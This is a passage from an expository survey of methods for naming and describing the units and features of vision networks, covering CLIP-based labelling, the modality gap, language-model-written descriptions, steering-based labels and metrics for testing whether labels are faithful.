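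To compare systems, they took the ten strongest features on each of a set of photographs and asked GPT-5 mini whether the thing each feature was named after was in the picture. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its own list. The margin was 26.2 points for MSAE, another SAE-based system, and 20.4 for DN-CBM. The systems also differ in their SAEs, vocabularies and use of patches, so the naming rule may account for only part of CFM's advantage. The test is also lenient, since a feature that responds to food but is named "plate" would pass on most pictures of meals.

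### Searching a network by text

DN-CBM and CFM can only label directions in CLIP's own space. SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues' auditing method, extends this labelling to networks trained without text. For each unit, it takes the images that activate the unit most, crops them to the region that contributed to the activation, embeds the crops with CLIP and averages the embeddings. The average gives the unit a position in CLIP's space, which Dreyer and colleagues also use to score how clear and how polysemantic the unit is. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average.

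A user can then search the network by typing a phrase. The program ranks the units by

s(phrase, unit) − s(empty, unit)

where s is cosine similarity and "empty" is the embedding of a prompt template with no concept filled in. Labelling works the other way round, by choosing the best phrase for a given unit. The second term is then the same for every phrase, so it can't change which one wins. It does provide a baseline, and a unit gets no label if no phrase beats the empty prompt.

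Unlabelled units can be informative. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the researchers inspected by hand the unlabelled units that contributed to the class "ox". Three responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in the dataset's photographs of oxen. A text search for "person" also found a unit for dark skin that the network used to recognise steel drums.

The researchers also audited a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They wrote one list of phrases for signs that doctors use, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and another for things that should not matter, such as hairs, plasters, rulers and reddish skin. They computed the embeddings with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The search matched unit 403 to measurement scales, unit 508 to blue plasters and unit 272 to red skin. Relevance scores, which estimate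 how much each unit contributes to a prediction, showed that red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. In the second, they discarded the affected training images and retrained the network with artefacts pasted onto random images, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test images, for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%. But after the units were removed, giving non-melanoma images a red tint still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts.

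The labels had therefore pointed to a real problem, since the tests with added artefacts did not depend on them. But the labels had not identified every unit involved. Other units presumably carried information about red skin, either as one of several meanings or too weakly for the search to find them.

### What the comparison assumes

Naming a unit by its nearest text relies on four premises:

1. Image embeddings and text embeddings are comparable.
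2. The text with the highest cosine similarity is also the closest in meaning.
3. At least one text embedding lies near the unit's direction.
4. The naming model distinguishes the same things as the network under study.

The methods depend on each premise to different degrees. DN-CBM largely satisfies the fourth premise by design, because the features it names come from CLIP. It depends more on the third, since nothing guarantees that a column of D resembles the embedding of any real image or caption. SemanticLens is safer in that respect because it averages the embeddings of real images, but it usually uses one model to name another's units.

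### The modality gap

CLIP's training makes an image more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but it does not require the two embeddings to be close in absolute terms. As *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) describes, matching pairs line up locally while image and text embeddings as a whole remain in separate regions. This separation is the modality gap. A common measure of it, used in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

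Liang and colleagues first identified the modality gap in 2022, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). They traced it to untrained encoders, which place images and texts in separate narrow cones, and argued that training preserves the separation. Others attribute the gap to the training objective, too little training, or captions that carry less information than their images.

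The gap sounds fatal to the first premise, but a little algebra shows that it need not be. Let v be the direction to be named, tᵢ the embedding of word i, scaled to length 1, and μ the average of all the word embeddings. Then

v·tᵢ = v·μ + v·(tᵢ − μ)

The first term is the same for every word, so the distance between the texts as a group and the images, however large, cannot by itself change which word scores highest. But it shifts all the scores together, so a similarity of 0.3, for example, means little unless one knows the usual scores for that model.

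If every direction contains some of the average image embedding, words near that average get the same increase in similarity for every unit and may become the label of many unrelated ones. In CFM, the offset b can have this effect, and the factor of 1.33 reduces it by giving the features more weight. A text that is the nearest neighbour of very many images is called a hub. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) links hubs to the finding that narrowing the modality gap does not reliably improve CLIP's predictions.

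Other attempts to close the gap have had mixed results. Already trained models can be corrected by shifting one group of embeddings towards the other or by deleting the few dimensions that separate them most, but *Decipher the Modality Gap* notes that both corrections can make performance worse. By contrast, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes a penalty that narrowed the gap and improved classification. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that even a gap of zero does not guarantee alignment. Two groups of embeddings can share a centre while pictures of dogs lie next to captions about cars.

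For labelling, it matters more whether a concept has the same direction in images as in text. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Most of the features were active mainly for images or mainly for texts. But some image features had a partner text feature that pointed in a similar direction and was active on the matching captions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) examines the assumption that a concept's image and text directions coincide, which underlies the use of a single SAE feature for both.

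The nearest-word rule can still name a dog feature correctly despite some mismatch, as long as the feature's direction is closer to "dog" than to any other word on the list. The margin for error shrinks as the list becomes more detailed, because it then includes words close to "dog", such as "puppy", "terrier" and "kennel". This limits the benefit of a larger vocabulary.

### Similarity and meaning

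The second premise is safest for single words. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) lists composition, counting and negation among CLIP's known weaknesses, and cites a 2023 study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues of when such models behave like "bags-of-words". A model that treated a caption only as a bag of words would give "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same embedding. DN-CBM avoids most of these problems by using one-word labels. But embedding a formula such as Mu and Andreas's "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" as a sentence would be risky, since CLIP might well place it near blue water.

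Lu and colleagues also show how an attempt to improve the comparison can distort meaning. They study the evaluation of image generators, where an earlier metric, Heterogeneous CLIPScore, measures how strongly an attribute is present in an image. It subtracts the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average attribute embedding from the attribute's, then takes the cosine similarity of the results. The subtraction seems a natural way to remove the modality gap.

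Suppose the list contains only two attributes, with embeddings p and q. Their average is (p + q)/2, so after subtraction they become

p − (p + q)/2 = (p − q)/2

q − (p + q)/2 = −(p − q)/2

The two vectors are now exact opposites, whatever the attributes mean. If the attributes are "sofa" and "couch" and an image scores 20 for "sofa", it must score −20 for "couch".

Longer lists weaken the effect but don't remove it. In a test with six attributes and the same images throughout, dropping "long hair" from the list reduced the score for "short hair" to nearly zero, and dropping "elder" almost doubled the score for "young". With 20,000 words, removing one would hardly change the average, so the problem mainly affects short lists such as those an auditor might write. Plain cosine similarity, as in DN-CBM, avoids the problem. SemanticLens also avoids it, because the empty prompt it uses as a baseline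 does not depend on the other phrases.

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of faces, using a list that also contained irrelevant entries such as "giraffe" and "sofa". On F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, plain cosine similarity scored 44.0, and subtracting averages lowered the score to 42.1. Their own method, which compares "a photo of X" with "a photo without X" for each attribute and also uses information from separate patches, scored 45.0, a small gain over plain cosine similarity.

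That method depends on CLIP making some use of the word "without", although CLIP handles negation poorly. To check this, the researchers subtracted the embedding of "not young" from that of "young" and compared the result with photographs of people of different ages. Average similarity fell in the expected order, from 0.037 for babies to 0.011 for adults and −0.027 for the elderly, but the differences were small. The researchers name newer encoders such as SigLIP as possible replacements for CLIP but did not test whether they handle composition or negation better.

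### Directions with no matching text

The third premise fails if a direction has no text near it, or if it takes several texts to describe. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, met both problems when they named directions inside CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between patches. They found these directions by factorising the heads' weight matrices, without running any images through the model. They note that if a direction stands for "a red apple" and the list has only "apple" and "red", the nearest-text rule returns only one of the two.

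The same thing would happen to the cat-or-car unit from the previous section. If the embeddings of "cat" and "car" were at right angles and the unit's direction lay halfway between them, its cosine similarity with each would be about 0.71. The rule would return only one of the words, with a score high enough to look convincing.

Gentile and colleagues instead describe a direction as a weighted sum of several texts. Their algorithm picks the text closest to the direction, subtracts the part that text explains, and repeats the search on the remainder. After the first pick, it gives a bonus to candidate texts that resemble those already chosen. The algorithm described one direction as a mixture of "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley", which is easy to summarise as winter.

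The bonus makes the descriptions easier to read, but it could hide a second meaning. Once the algorithm has chosen "cat", the bonus favours "kitten" over "car", even if "car" would explain more of the remainder. Without the bonus, the rebuilt directions were more accurate, but the lists often looked disjointed, which may partly reflect unrelated meanings in the directions themselves.

Even with 50 texts, none of the methods the researchers tried could rebuild every direction perfectly. They suggest that the remainder may be noise or information irrelevant to the task. In support, they replaced the original directions in CLIP's last layer with the text-based versions and found that classification accuracy hardly changed. But CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text embeddings of the class names, so it makes little use of anything text cannot express. A purely visual property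 could disappear from the directions without affecting accuracy on this test. A classifier trained directly on the image embeddings would be a stricter check.

### When another model supplies the name

The fourth premise matters most for SemanticLens. If CLIP cannot distinguish a blue-white veil from an ordinary blue patch, a search that uses CLIP will not find the unit that can. This is a good reason to use a CLIP model trained on skin lesions in the melanoma audit, although such models also have a modality gap.

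CLIP may also separate things that the other network groups together. Dreyer and colleagues found that one ResNet-50 used a mop-like unit to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog breed with a corded white coat. CLIP is likely to separate dogs from mops because their captions differ. Conversely, zebra stripes and fish stripes may lie close together in CLIP's space, while another network uses them to recognise different animals.

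Models trained in different ways may come to organise concepts similarly, which is one reason for optimism about this method. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested a demanding version of this idea by asking whether models trained on images, with no captions or class labels, represent the meaning of written words that appear in pictures.

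They printed 1,481 words and 80 made-up words onto the same 96 background photographs. For each printed word, they made a control image with a scrambled patch of texture in place of the letters. A word's direction is the average difference between the embeddings of the printed and control images, minus the average direction over the whole vocabulary. The two-attribute problem is negligible because that vocabulary average includes over 1,500 items.

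For each word, the researchers checked whether its partner, such as the capital of a country or a synonym, was among its ten nearest neighbours. Similar spelling could make related words look alike, so they excluded pairs with a shared root and checked that the remaining pairs had about as many letters in common as random pairs. They also ran the tests on an untrained network, which can only reflect the visual shape of the words.

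A further test compared the printed names of 200 ImageNet classes with pictures of the things themselves. The direction for a class was the average embedding of about 50 photographs, minus the average over all 1,000 classes. The last column below shows how often the right class was among the ten closest to its printed name:

| Model | Training | Capital found | Synonym found | Pictured class found |
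| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3-H | images only | 60% | 6% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | images only | 60% | 10% | 32.5% |
| DINOv2-G | images only | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| CLIP-B | images and captions | 55% | 20% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | images and captions | 18.3% | 6% | 63% |
| Untrained network | none | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

In DINOv3-H, the printed word "tiger" tends to lie near pictures of tigers, although nobody trained the model to connect them. The average cosine similarity between a name and its class was 0.234, almost the same as CLIP-B's 0.237. It was still 0.230 with only class photographs that had no detectable text, so labels visible in the photographs do not explain the match. Words and pictures can therefore share directions in a model that never had a text encoder, which supports the first and fourth premises.

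The support is limited. Of the 11 image-only models, only the two largest DINOv3 models showed the effect strongly, and a third model showed it weakly. Size alone does not explain this, since other models with a billion parameters or more did not show it. Synonyms were rarely neighbours, and DINOv3-H found words differing by one letter ten times as often as synonyms. Gjølbye and colleagues also note that the DINOv3 training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which may contain text. DINOv3 may therefore have learned some word meanings from words that appear together in pictures, which would make it less independent of language than "images only" suggests.

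The study also found that some newer encoders link written words with the objects they name. SigLIP2-B places printed names near the matching pictures, as do the large DINOv3 models, although DINOv2 did not. The study measured embeddings, not classification errors, so it does not show that a printed word would fool DINOv3 as it can fool CLIP. Goh and colleagues (2021) had already found CLIP neurons that respond to a concept whether it is drawn or written. Someone who read the label "tiger" on such a neuron would wrongly expect it not to respond to a page with the word "tiger" on it. Anyone labelling units in these models should therefore include pictures of written words in the probing set.

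## Descriptions written from the images that excite a unit most

A method that picks labels from a list can't return "grass, but only near animals" unless that phrase is on the list. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that use a model to write the descriptions. Most of these methods collect the images that activate a unit most strongly and prompt the model to describe what they have in common.

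### From word lists to free text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, one of the first such methods. One of the paper's examples is a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train it, the researchers had three people describe what the marked regions had in common for each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models.

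These answers trained two models. One estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the image set E with the words d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit. From 50 likely descriptions, MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d|E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any unit, as in CLIP-Dissect's soft WPMI. MILAN could name things missing from the earlier lists, such as splashes of water, but it performed poorly on images unlike its training examples. It mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it omitted the cupcakes from its label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

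*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the special training by combining ready-made models. In its method, Describe-and-Dissect, a captioning model describes each top image, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures of each candidate, and the method chooses a label largely by which pictures activate the neuron most. The new pictures can reveal that something the top images share is only a coincidence of the probing set. Human raters preferred these labels to MILAN's, though they saw only each neuron's ten top images.

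MAIA (2024) uses an agent for the whole task of describing a unit. The agent is a VLM that writes and runs small programs. It can fetch the unit's top images, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's activation on them, until it receives a prompt to conclude after 25 rounds. For example, it could remove the animals from a grassy scene and check whether the activation falls. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to label concepts.

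### LINE: guess, draw and measure

*LINE* replaces the agent's free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. It needs only the unit's activations, not the network's weights:

1. Average the unit's activations over 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones on a scoreboard, and rescore them on generated pictures.
2. Give the scoreboard to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask for a new concept of one to three words suggested by the high scorers.
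3. Have an image generator draw five pictures of that concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network and add the concept to the scoreboard with the unit's average activation as its score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds. Then ask the language model for one concept that sums up the top three, and score that too.

The concept with the highest score becomes the label. The language model never sees an image, so it has to guess the pattern from words and numbers alone. The run for neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes went as follows:

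| Round | Concept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4–7 | bar, weighted axis, iron, heavy bar | 0.10–0.23 |
| 8–9 | dumbbell, barbell (again) | 0.72, 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" scored far above every ImageNet name on the scoreboard. The later rounds were less useful because two repeated old concepts and the rest proposed only gym equipment. "Pool table" still ranked second at the end. The neuron may respond to two separate concepts, or pool tables and weights may share something, such as the kind of room they are in. The loop's results don't show which is true, and the paper acknowledges that the search tends to get stuck on the highest-scoring path.

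On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of neurons and from the starting list of ImageNet names for the rest. The search still depends on that list. For one feature related to graduation attire, the names were so far from the right label that the search never reached it. The method is also limited by its image generator, which can't draw some abstract concepts, such as "weighted axis".

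To check the labels, the researchers used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. For a neuron labelled "volcano", removing the volcano brought the neuron's activation close to zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or altered something else, so a person had to inspect the results.

### What the strongest images leave out

These methods share the assumption that a unit's strongest activations are representative of the rest. MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect rely on it when selecting images, and LINE does when scoring concepts, because it picks the concept that excites the unit most, regardless of how the unit responds to ordinary images.

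LINE's results show the effect of this. The loop raised average AUC, the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does, from 0.90 for the best labels on the starting scoreboard to 0.95 for the final labels. But the correlation between the label's presence in real photographs and the unit's activations rose only from 0.045 to 0.047, and it fell for three of the six networks. Joining the three best concepts with "and" helped more. For one network, it raised the correlation from 0.057 to 0.097, so the second and third concepts contained information that the top label left out.

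Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect its top images account for. They set the neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network. For each image x, they defined the neuron's impact I(x) as the average of its effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. If β is the fraction of images included, starting with those that activate the neuron most, their share of the total impact is

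TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The averages were:

| Top images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
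| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN describes a unit from the 15 images that excite it most, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. Each of the top 15 has about nine times the impact of an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total impact across all images.

The exact figures depend on setting the neuron to zero, which removes its ordinary background activity as well as its response to anything in particular. This may inflate the effect on unremarkable images. Replacing the activation with its average instead might give the top images a larger share, but even if their share were ten times higher, 15 images would account for less than 3% of the effect.

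The images that activate a neuron more weakly can show something different from those that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight bands and plotted which ImageNet classes appeared in each. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing in its highest bands and to dog-like animals in lower ones. The older methods they tested described only its top activations and missed the dogs. Neuron 140 responded to birds throughout its range, though the kinds of bird changed with activation level.

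One could defend the snow label by arguing that the neuron represents snow and that its weak response to dogs is interference from superposition. The impact measure can't show whether that is true, because interference that reaches the output also counts as impact. Either way, someone who wants to predict the neuron's activations, or the effect of removing it, needs to know about its response to dogs.

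As with La Rosa and Gilpin's bird classifier, the images that excite a unit most can be of a kind the network does not normally process. Bai and colleagues labelled neurons in a classifier of satellite photographs using a probing set that also included ImageNet and Broden. They found "fishing" labels on 41.65% of the neurons in the last group of layers. Removing all these neurons did not change the accuracy for any of the ten land types.

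Small image sets are still common. For example, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes each feature from at most five top-activating samples, but then checks the description on other samples.

### A unit as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to describe a unit's whole activation range as a weighted sum. For neuron 136, it would have a form like

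activation(x) ≈ w₁ P(snow | x) + w₂ P(dog | x) + …

Here P(snow | x) is the probability that image x contains snow. It can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP is trained to score each image-text pair separately, which suits photographs that contain several things. If the probabilities of all concepts had to add up to 1, a high score for snow would force a low score for a dog in the same picture. The researchers also calibrated SigLIP's scores against ImageNet labels so that they would behave like probabilities.

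To find the weights, the program first fits a regression with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds the final description one concept at a time, trying the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adding the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve it too little. The program uses 70% of the probing images for fitting and keeps 20% for testing.

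The concepts again come from a list. In the SigLIP version, the list consists of the dataset's class names, Broden's labels and 6,800 English nouns. The method therefore gives up free-text descriptions to cover the full range of activations. Its weights can also show that snow excites a neuron more than dog does, whereas a formula like "snow OR dog" in Mu and Andreas's method treats both concepts alike.

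To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model predict each neuron's activations on the test images from its label alone. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for weighted sums. The comparison favours weighted sums because they can contain up to ten concepts and are fitted to predict activations. Still, labels are supposed to predict activations, and those from the three older methods did so poorly.

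In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss on each image changed. Exact predictions would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation for every image would score 0. Weighted sums scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect's labels 0.022. Better predictors and descriptions might raise these scores, but Oikarinen and Weng believe much of the shortfall arises because many neurons have no simple description. They suggest applying the method to SAE features, which may be easier to describe.

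### Things that top images share by accident

A description can fit every top image and still be wrong about what the unit detects. If cats often sit in cartons, the top images for a carton-detecting unit may be full of cats, and a captioning model will probably include the cats in its description. Showing the model more top images won't help if they contain cats too.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* addresses this problem by adding similar images that do not excite the unit. For each top image, the method looks at the images that activate the unit less than average and picks the one closest to the top image in CLIP's embedding space. It might pair a cat in a carton with a cat on a sofa. Using these pairs can improve both the candidate labels and the choice between them.

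A VLM receives one grid of nine top images and another of their nine partners, and is prompted to name concepts that are present throughout the first grid and absent from the second. One feature's top images showed women in various settings, and its partner images showed mostly men. The VLM's labels focused on women when it was given both grids, but described broader attributes such as human activity when it was given only the top images. Adding the partners raised the average number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 across 200 SAE features with three labels each. The labels also predicted activations better with all but one of the VLMs tested, and the largest improvement was over 18%.

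To choose between candidates, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) adjusts the top-image embeddings that SemanticLens averages. Let p be the embedding of a top image and n that of its partner, both scaled to length 1. CSP replaces p with

v = p − γ(p·n)n

This removes some or all of what p shares with n, depending on γ, which lies between 0 and 1. CSP then combines the adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the closest text.

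As a simplified example, let "carton" be the direction (1, 0) and "cat" the direction (0, 1). A picture of a cat in a carton has the embedding p = (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to "cat". Its partner shows only a cat, so n = (0, 1) and p·n = 0.8. With γ = 1, v = (0.6, 0), which points exactly in the "carton" direction. With γ = 0.5, v = (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to "carton" but keeps part of the "cat" component.

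One SAE feature shows the same effect in practice. The older methods gave it labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", while CSP's label was "spider web". Pictures of webs excited the feature more, and one of its strongest images showed a web with no spider.

The researchers generated pictures of each label and measured the unit's average activation on them, as a share of its maximum on real images. CSP's scores were on average 14% higher than those of SemanticLens, 11% higher than those of weighted sums and 6% higher than those of CLIP-Dissect. For ResNet-50 with the standard word list, CSP scored 34.4% and SemanticLens 28.2%. Adding VLM-written labels to the list improved the methods' scores by 8% on average when the VLM saw only top images and by 10% when it also saw partners, so most of the improvement came from the richer vocabulary rather than the contrast with partners.

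These scores measure how strongly a label can excite a unit, and tests on generated images have their own biases. On real images from across the full activation range, the contrast made much less difference. With the standard word list, the average correlation between label and activation was 0.233 for SemanticLens, 0.242 for CSP and 0.276 for weighted sums. Contrastive images help separate the carton from the cat, but they can't reveal a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

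The subtraction can also remove too much. The partners for an elephant feature were other animals from the same habitat, so CSP subtracted most of what makes an elephant an animal and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

Skin images posed the same problem. Top images and their partners had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and with only the diagnostic classes as labels, full subtraction gave a lower correlation (0.122) than SemanticLens (0.183). After GPT-5.2 wrote extra labels from both sets of images, CSP with γ = 0.5 gave the highest correlation (0.253). In one case, several methods named a close-up photographic technique that the partner images also used, while CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks". But there is not yet a principled way to choose γ, and the selection of partner images depends on CLIP's similarity scores.

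Outside machine learning, *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) also uses weakly activating images to describe neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys.

### Steering a model that sees a blank image

Partner images remove some coincidences, but the evidence is still correlational. Researchers know what was in the picture when the unit was active, but not what the unit's activity does. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead artificially activate a feature and let the model describe the result.

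They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To label a feature, they give the VLM a plain white image and add the feature's direction d to the encoder's activations h at every position in one layer:

h → h + αd

The strength α is the same for all features, and the researchers chose it using 500 of them. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researchers prompt the VLM to describe the highlighted element of the image in one sentence. Kulkarni and colleagues used a similar procedure to test existing labels, but this method uses the VLM's answer as the label. Once the SAE exists, the method needs no probing images to write a label.

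A language model will usually give some answer, so Ferrando and colleagues ran the same procedure with random directions of equal length. Pictures generated from the resulting descriptions activated the features by only 0.008 on average, compared with 0.353 when the real directions were used. The descriptions therefore generally depend on the feature, but a single one can still be invented. Given the white image without any steering, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly reported a blank space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. The largest version also wrote the labels in the main experiments, so a single description of a bird there may not reflect the feature.

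The researchers compared steering with the usual method, in which the VLM sees the five images that activate the feature most. They also combined the two by adding the feature's direction while the VLM looked at those five images. The table gives the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, with the inactive parts of the top images hidden:

| Method | IoU with active regions | AUC on generated pictures | Activation on generated pictures |
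| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering, white image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Five top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 |

The IoU column measures the overlap between the area where the feature was active in new images and the area that a segmentation model marked as the described thing. Descriptions from steering scored as well as those from top images on this measure but worse on the other two, and combining the two methods scored best on all three. InternVL3 gave the same ranking on the two measures that use generated images.

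The combination may work better because some directions, like the baked-potato one in CFM, make little sense alone. Applying such a direction to a white image might give the VLM very little to describe, whereas the top images would show the potato.

Steering also avoids some mistakes about context. For one feature, the VLM described the top images as a bird on a branch among blossoms, but with steering it described a tangle of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between the two methods, and counted those that got a background description from steering but an animal description from another method. When the active regions of the top images were highlighted in colour, this happened for 125 features (42%), and still for 116 when steering was added. When the inactive regions were hidden, it happened for 23 features,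 or 12 with steering added. The researchers picked these features because the methods disagreed, so these rates don't apply to features in general.

Hiding the inactive regions therefore prevented far more of these mistakes than adding steering did, but it removes context that can be useful. For the middle layer of Gemma 3, descriptions from top images had an AUC of 0.723 when the inactive regions were hidden and 0.791 with highlighting.

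Steering tests the output side of a feature, meaning how the later layers and the language model interpret it. A bird that happens to sit on the branches in the top images can't affect the answer, because the VLM's input contains no bird. But the answer doesn't directly predict which images will activate the feature. A feature could respond to rulers and still make the model produce text about skin disease, in which case "rulers" would correctly describe its input side and "skin disease" its output side. This may be one reason steering scored lower on the AUC test, which checks only the input side.

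Comparing a feature's description from top images with its description from steering provides a check. Descriptions from top images tended to score better on generated pictures when they agreed more closely in meaning with the steering descriptions. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either description may be wrong, or what activates the feature may differ from its effect on the output.

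Steering descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. They also helped the researchers find features that seem to represent depth and perspective, such as one for out-of-focus backgrounds. But the method needs a language model that can read the encoder's output, so it can't directly label a stand-alone classifier like the VGG-16 melanoma network. Adding one direction everywhere on a white image also creates a state that no photograph is likely to produce, so a feature's effect on the description of that image may be a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer for a real photograph.

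## Testing whether a label is faithful

Researchers have scored labels by overlap, correlation, AUC and human approval, which makes their results hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of these tests share one form, which they call NeuronEval. Each test computes a number from the unit's activations on the probing images and the label's concept vector. Tests differ in their formula (the metric), the source of the concept vector, whether its entries stand for whole images or single pixels, and the choice of images. A test should use different images from those that produced the label, because a label can fit peculiarities of one image collection.

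The framework covers tests from 19 studies. For example, when people judge whether a label fits the images that activate a unit most, their answers form the concept vector, but only for those few images. The framework does not cover a few other tests. One is the MILAN paper's comparison of each label's wording with a human-written description of the same unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this test unreliable because it assumes that every unit has one correct description.

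### Recall, precision, IoU and correlation

Several metrics need yes-or-no entries. A common choice is to count the unit as active on a fixed share of images, such as the 5% with the highest activations, and to count the concept as present where its entry is at least 0.5. Let A be the set of images on which the unit is active and C the set of images that contain the concept. Then

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

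precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. These definitions treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activations. Other researchers, including Yan and colleagues, treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names, so a recall of 0.9 in one paper can be the same measurement as a precision of 0.9 in another.

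Correlation needs no cut-off for activations. For n images it is

ρ = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ꜀)

where aᵢ and cᵢ are the activation and the concept's entry for image i, ā and c̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σ꜀ are their standard deviations. It is 1 if the activation rises and falls exactly in step with the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the two dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The first three scores below are from the paper, and the correlations can be calculated from the same pictures.

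| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall can't detect that a label is too broad, because it is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision misses labels that are too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" score as perfectly as "pet". IoU is perfect only for "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because every picture shows one, so the label doesn't vary and can't predict anything.

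No metric can separate labels that are true of exactly the same pictures. "Dog or cat" would also get a perfect score on these six pictures, and telling it apart from "pet" would require adding a picture of another pet, such as a goldfish or a hamster.

Recall and precision are each misleading alone but informative together. High recall with low precision suggests that a label is too broad, and the reverse suggests that it is too narrow. IoU penalises both errors but doesn't show which one occurred. For the cat-or-car unit from the earlier example, the label "cat" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. If a unit responds only to flying birds, the label "bird" is too broad. A label is also too broad if it names something that happens to appear in all the top images, but the unit stays inactive on other images of that thing.

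### Two checks on the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two general checks. Both start from a unit's correct concept vector and damage it:

- In the missing-labels check, each image marked as containing the concept loses its mark with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels check, randomly chosen images gain a mark until about twice as many have one. This imitates a label that is too broad.

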